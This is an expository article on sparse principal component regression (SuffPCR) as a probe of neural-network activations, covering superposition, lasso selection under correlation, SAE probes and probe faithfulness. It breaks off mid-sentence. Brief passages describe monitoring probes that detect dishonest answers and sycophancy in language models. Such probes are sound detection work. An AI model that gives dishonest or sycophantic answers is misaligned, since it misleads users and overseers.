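# Sparse principal component regression as a probe of neural network activations

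## What is sparse principal component regression, and what would make a probe faithful?

Sparse principal component regression is a statistical method for predicting an outcome from many correlated measurements. It looks for a few directions along which the measurements vary most, builds those directions from a small subset of the measurements, and predicts the outcome from each example's position along them. *Sufficient principal component regression for pattern discovery in transcriptomic data* (Ding, Zentner and McDonald, 2022) proposed a version called SuffPCR for gene expression data. In this setting, a laboratory may measure thousands of genes in about a hundred patients, and biologists want a short list of genes to study further.

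Neural networks pose a similar problem. A language model computes thousands of numbers for every word it processes, and many of them are correlated. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work inside, want to know which of these numbers carry a concept such as past tense. Their standard tool is the probe, a simple model that predicts the concept from the numbers. A probe built by sparse principal component regression would also produce a short list of these numbers. How much we should trust that list depends on what we take it to show.

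### Principal components and regression

Suppose a table $X$ has one row for each of $n$ examples and one column for each of $p$ measurements, with every column shifted to average zero. The covariance matrix $S = X^\top X/n$ holds the variance of each column on its diagonal and, off the diagonal, how much each pair of columns varies together. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the $d$ perpendicular directions that capture the most total variance. These directions span the principal subspace and are the columns of the $p \times d$ matrix $V_d$. Principal component regression replaces the $p$ columns of $X$ with the $d$ coordinates $XV_d$ and regresses the outcome on them by ordinary least squares, which yields $d$ coefficients $\gamma$. The product $\beta = V_d\gamma$ gives one weight for each original column.

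Suppose the data have three columns, each with variance 1. The first two have correlation 0.9, and the third is independent of both. The principal directions are then $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, $(0, 0, 1)$ and $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, with variances 1.9, 1 and 0.1. A regression on the first direction alone gives the first two columns equal weights and the third column zero weight, because the third row of $V_1$ is zero.

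Ding and colleagues point out that ordinary PCA uses every gene in the table, and that when genes outnumber patients it can miss the true directions even if the first of them would explain the data perfectly. Sparse PCA adds the requirement that many entries of $V_d$ be zero. Row sparsity, where whole rows are zero, is the useful kind for regression because each zero row gives the corresponding column of the data a weight of zero, whatever $\gamma$ is. SuffPCR estimates a row-sparse subspace and then regresses the outcome on it.

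### What the columns are in a neural network

A network's activations are the numbers its layers compute for a given input. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, researchers can take the columns of the table from at least three places.

One is the residual stream, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the channel through which a transformer's components exchange information. At any depth, it holds the initial representation of the token (a word or piece of a word) plus everything earlier components have added. In Llama-2-7B, an open-weight language model from 2023, it has 4,096 coordinates.

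Another is the set of neurons in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks that expand the residual stream into a much larger set of numbers and pass each number separately through a nonlinear function. Because the function acts on one neuron at a time, the neuron axes have a special role in the computation, and researchers call them a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such basis, since one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the computation. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) therefore concentrated on MLP neurons in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, because they saw little reason to expect a few coordinates to carry a concept without a privileged basis.

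The columns can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that approximates each activation vector as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. For an activation vector $h$, the encoder computes $z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}})$, usually with several times as many latents as $h$ has coordinates. Training balances accurate reconstruction against the amount of latent activity. In an SAE, "sparse" means that few latents are active on any one input, though most may be active somewhere in a large data set. In sparse PCA, a row-sparse subspace involves only a few columns over the whole data set.

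Papers in both fields use the word "feature", but with different meanings. Ding and colleagues use it for a column of the table, such as a gene. Gurnee and colleagues note that their field has no agreed definition, and use it for a property of the input that most people would recognise. Barez and colleagues use it for a geometric structure in the activations that corresponds to such a property. From here on, a *variable* is one column of a regression's input data, whether a gene, a neuron, a residual-stream coordinate or a latent, and a *concept* is the human-understandable property that a probe predicts.

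A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant, $w^\top x + b$. For a yes-or-no concept, it turns that score into a probability. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), the technique came from neuroscience, where researchers used linear decoders to study what biological neural networks represent. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe with at most $k$ nonzero weights. Gurnee and colleagues fitted such probes for more than 100 concepts in seven language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At $k = 1$, the probe amounts to a single neuron with a threshold. The variables can also be latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports probes on 1, 20 or 100 latents that classify texts by sentiment, emotion or topic.

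### Superposition

A concept may need more than one neuron. The best-known proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for some of them must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two yes-or-no concepts, $f_1$ and $f_2$, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each concept is present with probability $p$, independently of the other. A decoder that reads a positive value as $f_1$ and a negative value as $f_2$ fails only when both concepts are present, which happens with probability $p^2$. This decoder explains a fraction $1 - p/(1-p)$ of the variance in each concept, which approaches 1 as the concepts become rare. The best linear decoder explains exactly half, however rare they are. A poor result from a linear probe is therefore weak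 evidence that a concept is missing from the activations.

A rotation can look like superposition. Suppose two concepts lie along perpendicular directions, each halfway between two neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both concepts, even though the directions do not overlap. A linear probe with two weights separates the concepts perfectly, but a 1-sparse probe cannot. The residual stream has thousands of coordinates and no privileged axes, so the same effect could spread a cleanly represented concept over nearly all of them. No sparse probe could then capture the concept, however well it chose its coordinates.

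Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons came to respond to several concepts even though there were no more concepts than neurons.

### Three correlations

Sparse principal component regression uses correlations between activation variables. The covariance matrix of a set of neurons captures these correlations. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) measures them for MLP neurons that respond selectively to semantic roles, the parts that words play in an event (who did what to whom). Across the test sentences, pairs of neurons selective for the same role had a mean correlation of about 0.24, and pairs selective for different roles had a mean correlation of about 0.10.

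Concepts also correlate in the data itself. For example, texts that mention December often mention Christmas. A probe for "is a politician" may instead detect "is about politics", and Gurnee and colleagues warn that researchers cannot distinguish the two using a data set of only people's names. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied how such correlations shape a representation. They trained small autoencoders to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of Wikipedia text. When the compression was severe, or when training penalised large weights, related words formed clusters. The months formed a circle that matched their pattern of co-occurrence.

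Concepts can be correlated without the neurons being correlated, and vice versa. Suppose again that two concepts each lie halfway between two neuron axes. If the concepts are independent, with variances 3 and 1, then each neuron has variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 0.5. If the concepts instead have equal variance and are strongly correlated, the neurons have zero correlation. More generally, when activations are a sum of concept directions, $h = Wf$, their covariance is $W\Sigma_f W^\top$. This matrix depends on both the concept covariance, $\Sigma_f$, and the concept directions, $W$, and we can't separate the two from it alone.

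An SAE may not undo the mixing, so its latents may not correlate as the concepts do. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that when a dictionary has too few latents, training can lower the reconstruction error by letting one latent cover a blend of correlated concepts. In a toy case with one latent and two concepts, where the second concept occurs only with the first, the loss has its only minimum at such a blend. With only one latent, the correlation between the concepts cannot appear as a correlation between latents. Dictionaries wide enough for both concepts recovered them despite the correlation. But the number of concepts in a real language model is unknown, so it is hard to tell in advance whether a given dictionary is wide enough.

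Sparse PCA picks out groups of neurons that vary together. This alone doesn't show whether a group corresponds to one concept, several related concepts or an accident of layout.

### Three claims about a short list of variables

Someone who calls a sparse probe "faithful" may mean only that its score depends on no variables other than those shown. Every sparse linear probe meets this standard by construction. If $A$ is the set of variables with nonzero weights, the score is $b + \sum_{j \in A} w_j x_j$, so changing only variables outside $A$ leaves it unchanged. This holds even for a probe on five randomly chosen neurons, so it is no reason to prefer sparse principal component regression to other sparse linear probes. The guarantee also covers only the probe's input variables. If these are five latents, each is a function of the whole activation vector, so the score may change with any coordinate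 of the residual stream.

One can dispute whether the probe's list of variables is right. Statisticians usually call the list right if it contains exactly the variables whose true regression coefficients are nonzero, a property called support recovery. The true coefficients are those for the population from which the examples come. In the linear model that Ding and colleagues use, the outcome equals $x^\top\beta^*$ plus noise, and the true coefficients are $\beta^* = \Sigma^{-1}\Phi$, where $\Sigma$ is the population covariance of the variables and $\Phi$ is their covariance with the outcome.

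Correlation makes support recovery difficult. In the three-column example, suppose the outcome equals the first column, so the true support is that column alone. A regression on the leading direction still gives the first two columns a weight of one half each, and it explains 95 per cent of the variance. The probe is accurate and sparse, but one of the two columns it selects is wrong, and held-out accuracy would do little to reveal the mistake.

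An interpretability researcher probably also wants to know whether the network itself uses the selected variables. The formula for $\beta^*$ can't show this, because it depends only on the activations and labels, not on what later layers compute. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) defines a suitable standard, called intervention faithfulness. To test a probe, we shift the activations along its direction so that the represented value of the concept changes from $f$ to $f + \delta f$. The probe is faithful to the extent that the network's output becomes the correct output for the new value.

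Emneby and colleagues run one of their tests on years of birth in Llama-2-7B. For example, they give the model the name of a person born in the 1920s and replace the activation's component along the probe's direction with the component for somebody born in the 1980s. If the model uses that direction, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s. They measure the remaining distance as a mean squared error, so a probe can be more or less faithful.

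A probe can have perfect support recovery and no intervention faithfulness. Suppose, in the three-column example, that the label equals the first column but later layers read only the second. A probe on the first column recovers the support perfectly, but intervening on that column alone does not change the output. The column the network uses has a true coefficient of zero, so a theorem about support recovery, however strong, cannot establish what a network uses.

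The two recent surveys largely agree on what a successful probe shows. Barez and colleagues accept it as evidence that a network encodes a concept but not, without an intervention, as evidence that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues grade claims on six levels, with accurate decoding at the second and an intervention that moves behaviour through the claimed pathway at the fifth. They place identification, the recovery of the directions along which a network stores its concepts, between these two. Identification differs from support recovery because it concerns directions rather than columns. In the rotation example, one could know both directions exactly and still have no single neuron to name for either concept.

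### Why gene data suggested the transfer

Ding and colleagues designed SuffPCR for tables with many more measurements than observations, in which some measurements may form correlated groups and the outcome depends on only a few of those groups. One of their data sets, on acute myeloid leukaemia, has 6,283 genes and 116 patients. Unlike some earlier methods, SuffPCR does not require the groups to be specified in advance. A short list of genes is useful because biologists can study five genes faster, more cheaply and in more depth than 50 or 100, for example by knocking out each gene in turn.

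Much of this description fits activations. Neurons are numerous and correlated, nobody has a list of which ones belong together, and it is easier to test five of them by intervention than 5,000. Labels can also be scarce. *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space* (2026) describes probes that predict a person's brain response to a word from the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B, a language model with 3,584 residual-stream coordinates. The study first reduced these to 50 principal components, on the grounds that 3,584 were too many for reliable regression with about 5,000 words per participant.

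The parallel is weaker in one respect, because unlabeled activation vectors are much easier to obtain than data from new patients, and PCA needs no labels. *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space* already takes some advantage of this by fitting its components on all 12,200 words in the study, more than any one participant's data contained. The shortage of examples that makes PCA unreliable for genes is partly avoidable for activations, but a shortage of labels still limits the regression that follows.

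Repeated searches of preprints, updated for late 2026, found no study that fits SuffPCR or any other sparse principal component regression to a network's activations. The dense version is already in common use. Besides the brain-response study, *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) fits linear probes in a space of 64 principal components to reduce noise and make comparisons between probes more stable.

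The most similar method is the Principal Activations Probe from *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026). It projects the residual stream onto its top principal components, then fits a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Dai and colleagues hoped the projection would restrict the probe to information the model uses, but they tested causal use separately and found information in earlier layers that later computation bypassed. The components in all three studies are dense combinations of residual-stream coordinates, so the probes don't give a short list of variables to test for faithfulness.

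## How are sparse probes built today, and what do correlated variables do to them?

The largest language model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has 16,384 MLP neurons in each layer. There are about $10^{29}$ ways to choose eight of them, too many to try every set. Researchers instead use a selection rule to choose $k$ variables, then fit an ordinary logistic regression to those variables alone. When variables are correlated, the usual rules can choose the wrong ones, and this may be hard to detect from the probe's accuracy.

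### Rules for choosing k variables

The fastest rule, the mean difference, ranks neurons by the size of the gap between their average activation on examples that have the concept and their average on examples that don't. For a yes-or-no label, this is the same as ranking neurons by the size of their covariance with the label, because the covariance is $\pi(1-\pi)$ times the mean difference, where $\pi$ is the fraction of examples that have the concept. The rule is therefore a form of marginal screening, which keeps the variables that are individually most strongly related to the outcome.

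Mutual information and the F-statistic also score neurons one at a time. Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label, so it can detect relationships other than a shift in the average. The F-statistic compares the variation between the two classes with the variation within them, so large activations alone don't raise a neuron's score.

Other selection rules consider the neurons jointly. One fits a logistic regression to all of them with an L1 penalty, a term in the loss proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, and the neurons with the largest remaining weights are kept. Adaptive thresholding trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, refits the probe on them and repeats. Gurnee and colleagues used it to shrink probes from 256 neurons to one.

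Optimal sparse probing searches directly for the best set of $k$ neurons. It trains a support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, with at most $k$ nonzero weights. A cutting-plane algorithm repeatedly proposes a set of neurons and uses the result to tighten a lower bound on the loss that any set could achieve. If the bound equals the loss of the best set found so far, no other set can do better.

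In their experiments, however, Gurnee and colleagues kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference for each combination of model, layer and concept before applying any selection rule, mainly to save computing time. The optimal search started from only 50 neurons. This filter excluded neurons with a small mean difference from every probe, even if they would have been useful in combination with others.

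They compared the rules by F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds. The scores below are averages over all concepts and models, measured on held-out data at the best layer for each concept.

| Selection rule | F1, k = 1 | F1, k = 4 | F1, k = 8 | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
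| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal search | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The joint rules have a small advantage once the probe has several neurons. At $k = 8$, L1 weights beat the mean difference by 0.016 but take about 27 times as long. The optimal search often reached its one-minute time limit, especially at larger $k$, so many of its probes were not proven optimal.

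Gurnee and colleagues found it impressive that such simple rules did so well, and suggested using a fast rule to find candidates and an optimal method to refine them. But the comparison can't show how much the filter hurt performance, because every rule used filtered neurons. Similar F1 scores also don't mean that the rules selected similar neurons. In a separate test on compound words such as "social security", one to five neurons usually stood out, but all of the 50 best single neurons in a layer had high F1 scores, so two rules could select quite different neurons and predict almost equally well.

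Marginal screening is still standard in 2026, now mostly for SAE latents. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) selects the one or five latents with the largest mean difference, after dividing each latent by its average activation when active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranks latents by the mutual information between whether they fire and the class label. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* screens latents by mean difference, then fits a logistic regression with an L1 penalty.

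### When a correlated variable outranks the right ones

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ each have variance 1, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, and $x_3$ has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. The outcome is $y = x_1 + x_2$, so the true support is $x_1$ and $x_2$. The outcome is a number rather than a yes-or-no label to keep the arithmetic exact.

Screening ranks $x_3$ first because its covariance with the outcome is $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have a covariance of 1. This is sensible for a probe with one variable, since $x_3$ alone explains 72 per cent of the variance in $y$ and either of the others explains 50 per cent. With two variables, screening keeps $x_3$ and adds $x_1$ or $x_2$, which explains 78 per cent, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ together explain all of it. Optimal search would find the correct pair, as would adaptive thresholding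 with a light penalty, because a regression on all three variables gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ weights of 1 and $x_3$ a weight of 0. But neither method can find the pair if a filter has already removed $x_1$ or $x_2$.

Screening can also miss a relevant variable. With the same three variables, if $y = x_3 - 0.6x_1$, the covariance of $x_1$ with $y$ is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$, although its true coefficient is $-0.6$. The irrelevant $x_2$ has a covariance of 0.6 with $y$, so screening for two variables keeps $x_3$ and $x_2$. Collecting more examples makes this mistake more likely. Ding and colleagues report that leukaemia data violate the assumption that rules out such cases.

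The lasso, which is least squares with an L1 penalty, considers all the variables together. It chooses the weights $b$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,(y - x^\top b)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |b_j|,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means a heavier penalty and usually fewer variables. It might seem that this would solve the problem, but in the first example it doesn't.

With unlimited data, we can calculate the lasso's weights for every penalty $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 1.2, all the weights are zero. Between 1.2 and 0.7, only $x_3$ has a nonzero weight. Below 0.7, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have weight $1 - \tfrac{10}{7}\lambda$, and $x_3$ has weight $\tfrac{5}{7}\lambda$. The weight of $x_3$ then reaches zero only when $\lambda$ does, so no positive penalty selects exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$.

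Zhao and Yu described the general pattern in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (2006). They showed that, apart from a technicality, the lasso finds the true support with enough data if and only if an "irrepresentable condition" holds. Let $A$ be the true support and $s_A$ the signs of the true coefficients. The condition requires that, for every variable $j$ outside $A$,

$$\left|\Sigma_{jA}\,\Sigma_{AA}^{-1}\,s_A\right| < 1.$$

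We can check the condition by regressing each irrelevant variable on the relevant ones, multiplying each coefficient by the sign of the corresponding true coefficient, and adding up the results. In the example, regressing $x_3$ on $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives coefficients of 0.6 and 0.6, which sum to 1.2, so the condition fails. If the correlations were 0.4, the sum would be 0.8 and the lasso would succeed. It would also succeed with the original correlations if the outcome were $x_1 - x_2$, because the two terms would cancel. Because the condition depends on the true coefficients as well as the correlations, we can't check it fully without knowing the coefficients we are trying to estimate.

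Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman (2025), in *Bad estimation, good prediction*, cite a study which found that gene expression, methylation and microRNA data from three types of cancer often violate this condition, even when the true model is sparse. They add that the condition is generally hard to satisfy when variables far outnumber examples, because the columns of the data table must then be combinations of one another.

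### Near-duplicates

In the first example, the lasso selects a wrong variable along with the right ones. If two variables are almost copies, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the other, and the choice is close to arbitrary.

Suppose two variables in a sample each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.99, and their covariances with the outcome are 0.70 and 0.69. For every penalty between about 0.0015 and 0.70, the lasso gives all the weight to the first variable. If the two covariances were swapped, it would give all the weight to the second. With 200 examples and an outcome of variance 1, chance alone produces gaps of about 0.01 between the two covariances, so the lasso could easily select the second variable instead in a new sample.

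If two variables are exact copies, so that $x_1 = x_2$, only the sum of their weights affects the prediction. Weights of 1 and 0 have the same L1 penalty as weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so the lasso objective doesn't favor either pair.

The elastic net breaks this tie by adding a second penalty, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_2\sum_j b_j^2$. The sum of squares is 1 for the first pair of weights and 0.5 for the second, so this penalty favors sharing the weight. In the near-duplicate example, the lasso with $\lambda = 0.3$ gives weights of 0.40 and 0. Adding the squared penalty with $\lambda_2 = 1$ gives about 0.137 and 0.127, and exchanging the covariances now makes little difference. The total weight is smaller because the second penalty also shrinks the weights.

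The elastic net is an improvement for someone who wants to know which neurons go together, because it tends to select or drop near-duplicates as a group. Principal components behave similarly, in that any component with nonzero variance gives identical columns equal weight. But the elastic net still fails in the earlier example with $y = x_1 + x_2$, where no combination of its two penalties selects exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$.

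Sharing weight can also cause trouble for adaptive thresholding, which Gurnee and colleagues fitted with elastic net penalties. Suppose ten near-copies of an important neuron share a total weight of 1, about 0.1 each, and an unrelated neuron has a weight of 0.2. Each copy then looks less important than the unrelated neuron. If the next step removes only a few copies, refitting the probe shifts their weight to the others, but if it removes all ten, the probe loses the signal.

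The conflict between short lists and repeatable ones is general. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, proved that no learning algorithm can be both sparse and stable. Stability here means that a small change to the training data, such as leaving out one example, has little effect on the model's performance. The conflict arises because two columns may match throughout the training data but differ on a new example, so a method that keeps only one of them can make very different predictions depending on which it keeps. The lasso is unstable in this sense, whereas regression with only the squared penalty is stable but gives every variable some weight.

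This result concerns guarantees that hold for all data sets, so a particular sparse probe might still be quite stable in practice. Refitting it on random subsets of the data would give some idea of whether it is. But combining many such refits does not necessarily lead to one answer. Bratsberg and colleagues cite work on gene data in which methods of this kind still produced sets of variables with almost no overlap but similar accuracy.

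Another possible remedy is to remove the correlation before selecting variables. Ghorbani and Yılmaz (2015), in *Sparse Regression with Highly Correlated Predictors*, sort the columns into clusters, average each cluster to find its centre, and subtract the part of each column and of the outcome that the centres can explain. They then run a standard sparse regression on what remains. If the columns scatter randomly around their cluster centres, the cleaned columns are, with high probability, suitable for sparse recovery.

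The proof assumes that the clusters and their centres are known or accurately estimated, and the algorithm needs the number of clusters in advance. None of these is known for neurons. Subtracting the centres also discards most of the signal when the columns are very similar. If each column shares 99 per cent of its variance with its cluster centre, the remainder has a tenth of the original standard deviation, but the noise in the outcome barely shrinks. A method for activations would ideally find the groups itself and use what their members have in common.

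### Accurate predictions from the wrong list

Bratsberg and colleagues argue that a sparse probe can be accurate even when many variables matter. They study a model in which a few hidden factors drive both the measured variables and the outcome. For genes, the factors might be shared biological pathways. The measured variables are $x = A^\top f + e$ and the outcome is $y = \beta^\top f + \varepsilon$, where $f$ holds the factors and $e$ and $\varepsilon$ are noise. Every variable that responds to a relevant factor carries some information about it, so the best linear predictor may give all these variables nonzero weights.

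In the simplest case, each of 100 variables equals a shared factor plus its own independent noise, and the factor and each noise term have variance 1. If the outcome is the factor itself, the best predictor explains 99 per cent of the variance and gives every variable a weight of $1/101$, so the true support is all 100 variables. A probe on any $k$ of the variables explains $k/(k+1)$ of the variance, which is 83 per cent for five variables and 95 per cent for twenty. All of the about 75 million possible sets of five do equally well.

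The main theorem in *Bad estimation, good prediction* extends this idea to the lasso. It assumes that each factor influences a substantial share of the variables and that the noise has bounded variance in every direction. As the number of variables grows, the number of nonzero true coefficients can grow too, but the sum of their absolute values stays bounded, which is enough for the lasso to predict well. With a suitable penalty, the bound on its prediction error falls as variables are added, even as the short list of variables it selects becomes a worse description of the true coefficients.

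One simulation study reran an example from the original elastic net paper, in which two independent factors each drive three variables. Variables within a group are almost perfectly correlated, either positively or negatively, and all six have nonzero true coefficients. Over 100 simulations, the elastic net came much closer to those coefficients, but the lasso predicted new outcomes better. Choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would therefore have favored the lasso, even though its weights were less accurate.

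Bratsberg and colleagues cite an example of this problem in a breast cancer data set, where several different lists of 70 genes predicted survival equally well. Similar redundancy among neurons would explain why the selection rules in the table above had such similar scores. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that sparse probing can miss important neurons that duplicate others, because it looks for the smallest sufficient set. They suggest repeatedly removing the selected neurons and probing again to find the rest.

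### What sparsity costs in accuracy

How much accuracy a probe loses when it is limited to a few neurons varies widely between concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond almost only to French text or to Go code, so a single neuron can be enough. They failed to find a "falsehood" neuron, and sparse probes did poorly at telling true statements from false ones. Accuracy kept rising until the probe had about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90 per cent at the best layer. They suspect that even this probe detected endings to which the model gave a low probability, rather than falsehood.

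SAE latents could in principle let probes use only a few variables with less loss of accuracy, since training encourages each latent to stand for one concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B. It compared SAE probes that used 16 or 128 latents with five methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression with a squared penalty, and PCA followed by unpenalised logistic regression. It scored each probe by AUC, the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one.

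The study tested whether adding SAE probes to a researcher's options improves results. For each task, it chose the method with the best validation score, first from the five alternatives and then from a larger set that included SAE probes, and compared the test scores of the two chosen methods. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

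The researchers expected SAE probes to do better in harder conditions, where a good set of variables should matter more. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent, but SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain in either case. Results from the smallest training sets are not very informative, because many methods had perfect validation scores and the procedure broke ties in favour of SAE probes. When the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels, a 128-latent probe did worse on average than logistic regression.

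SAE probes also often generalised worse on eight tasks where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples. One latent identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations of the sentences. It did not respond to the French phrase at all, and a probe that depends on only one or two variables will miss whatever those variables fail to detect.

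Using a single latent helped in one case. The CoLA data set labels sentences as grammatical or not, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels in a sample. A single latent, a 128-latent probe and logistic regression, all trained on the original labels, were about equally accurate when scored against the vote. But on the sentences where the vote and the original label disagreed, the single latent did best and logistic regression did worst. This fits the idea that a probe with few weights is less able to learn labelling errors, though it is only one data set.

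These results don't show how much accuracy a probe loses through sparsity alone, since the SAE probes differ from the alternatives in which variables they use as well as how many. Among the SAE probes, though, accuracy rose with the number of latents in the probe on almost every task. SAEs with more latents active at once also made better probes, while dictionary size hardly mattered.

How well SAE probes compare also depends on the strength of the alternatives. When SAE probes used only the last token of each text, they beat the alternatives on 2.2 per cent of tasks. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole text raised this to 19.6 per cent, on a subset of 60 tasks. It fell to 8.7 per cent when the alternatives could use the whole text too.

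Researchers who build probes for safety monitoring may have very few positive examples, because misbehavior is hopefully rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers from one to ten positive examples. Compared with balanced training sets, training with 1,750 negatives raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam, and training with 340 negatives raised it by 0.055 on honesty. The gain on spam was only 0.012 when they tested the probes on text messages instead of emails. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain from extra negatives almost disappeared.

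However, adding negative examples can't fully solve the selection problem. With one positive example, a latent's mean difference is the gap between its value on that example and its average on the negatives, so screening partly selects latents that respond to unrelated content in that text. Tyagi and Heimersheim reduced this risk by letting 1,024 latents through the screen before applying an L1 penalty. They also point out that the mean difference can favour latents with large activations over those that separate the classes better. According to earlier results they cite, correcting for scale improves probes with fewer than 32 latents but is unnecessary for larger ones, so the choice of screening rule matters most for the short lists of latents that people would want to read.

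Newer comparisons have produced broadly similar results. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that probes on SAE latents and probes on raw activations both averaged 92.21 per cent accuracy. A slower method, which solves a separate optimisation problem to find each example's sparse code, reached 92.38 per cent and beat the raw activations on six of eight data sets. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a type of SAE that outperformed its competitors on the sparse-probing tasks of SAEBench, a standard test suite for SAEs, but had only a marginal advantage on the broader set of 113 tasks.

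*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) argues for accepting some loss of accuracy. It trains probes for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, on two sizes of Gemma 2. The SAE probe was less accurate than the residual-stream probe, but it had a few large weights and the rest were near zero. The residual-stream probe had thousands of small weights and no outliers, which the paper interprets as a sign that most coordinates carry less signal. But without a privileged basis, even a strong signal can be spread over many coordinates, so small weights are a poor measure of its strength.

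There is less evidence on principal components. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, logistic regression on the full activations had the best test score on more tasks than any other baseline, including PCA regression. The PCA version used at most 100 components, chosen by variance without using the labels, so it would miss a concept that explains little of the variance in the activations. Sparse principal component regression would have the same weakness, and the benefit of a short list would have to make up for it.

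## How does SuffPCR choose its variables, and how well did it do on gene data?

SuffPCR groups variables by how they vary together and uses the outcome only at the end. Ding and colleagues designed it as an alternative to supervised principal components, a popular method for gene data that uses the outcome at the start.

### Screening before PCA

According to *Supervised Principal Components for regression and survival analysis*, a CRAN software guide, supervised principal components first scores each gene by its own relationship with the outcome and discards genes that score below a threshold. It then runs PCA on the rest and regresses the outcome on the first component or first few. Because the first step is marginal screening, the method can miss relevant genes, as in the earlier example with three variables.

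A gene that has zero covariance with the outcome can even have the largest coefficient in absolute value. Hong (2016) shows how to construct examples. Suppose eleven variables each have variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. If ten have a coefficient of 1 and the last has a coefficient of $-5$, the last one's covariance with the outcome is $10 \times 0.5 - 5 = 0$.

Ding and colleagues used the leukaemia data to show how badly screening could do. The true coefficients were unknown, so they constructed a set. They estimated the covariance of each of the 6,283 genes with the outcome, kept the 116 largest values and set the rest to zero, which gave the vector $\Phi$. They then estimated the inverse covariance matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ with the graphical lasso, which sets many entries to zero, and treated $\beta^* = \Sigma^{-1}\Phi$ as the true coefficients. Screening can find only the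 116 genes whose covariance with the outcome is nonzero.

| Zeros in $\Sigma^{-1}$ | Genes with nonzero coefficients | Share of these that screening misses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 99.9% | 3.3% | 43% |
| 99.6% | 8.4% | 78% |
| 98.9% | 23.5% | 92% |
| 97.5% | 50.2% | 96% |
| 95.3% | 77.9% | 98% |

When 99.9 per cent of the entries in $\Sigma^{-1}$ are zero, each gene has only a few nonzero entries in its row, but these are enough to give about 200 genes nonzero coefficients. Screening misses 43 per cent of those genes. The last rows of the table are weaker evidence against screening, because any short list would miss most of the true genes if half or more of all genes had nonzero coefficients. The zero covariances are also artificial, since most were small but nonzero in the original data. A more lenient screen would therefore have kept some of those genes.

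### From correlations to a subspace

SuffPCR relies on a different fact about coefficients. If the outcome depends on the variables only through the principal subspace, a variable whose row in $V_d$ is zero has a true coefficient of zero. A zero row is therefore sufficient for leaving a variable out, which is where the "sufficient" in the method's name comes from.

SuffPCR first standardises every column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that $S = X^\top X/n$ is the correlation matrix. It then estimates a sparse principal subspace with a version of FPS, a sparse PCA method from *Fantope Projection and Selection* by Vu, Cho and colleagues.

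FPS works with the $p \times p$ matrix $H = V_dV_d^\top$, which projects any point onto the subspace. The diagonal entry $H_{jj}$ is the squared length of row $j$ of $V_d$, and it measures how much variable $j$ contributes to the subspace on a scale from 0 to 1. The diagonal entries add up to $d$. Vu and colleagues estimate the subspace as a whole because estimates of its individual directions can be unreliable when their variances are close. $H$ is the same whichever perpendicular directions we use to describe the subspace.

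Ideally, one would maximise the variance that the subspace captures, minus a penalty on the number of nonzero rows, but this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. FPS replaces it with an easier one:

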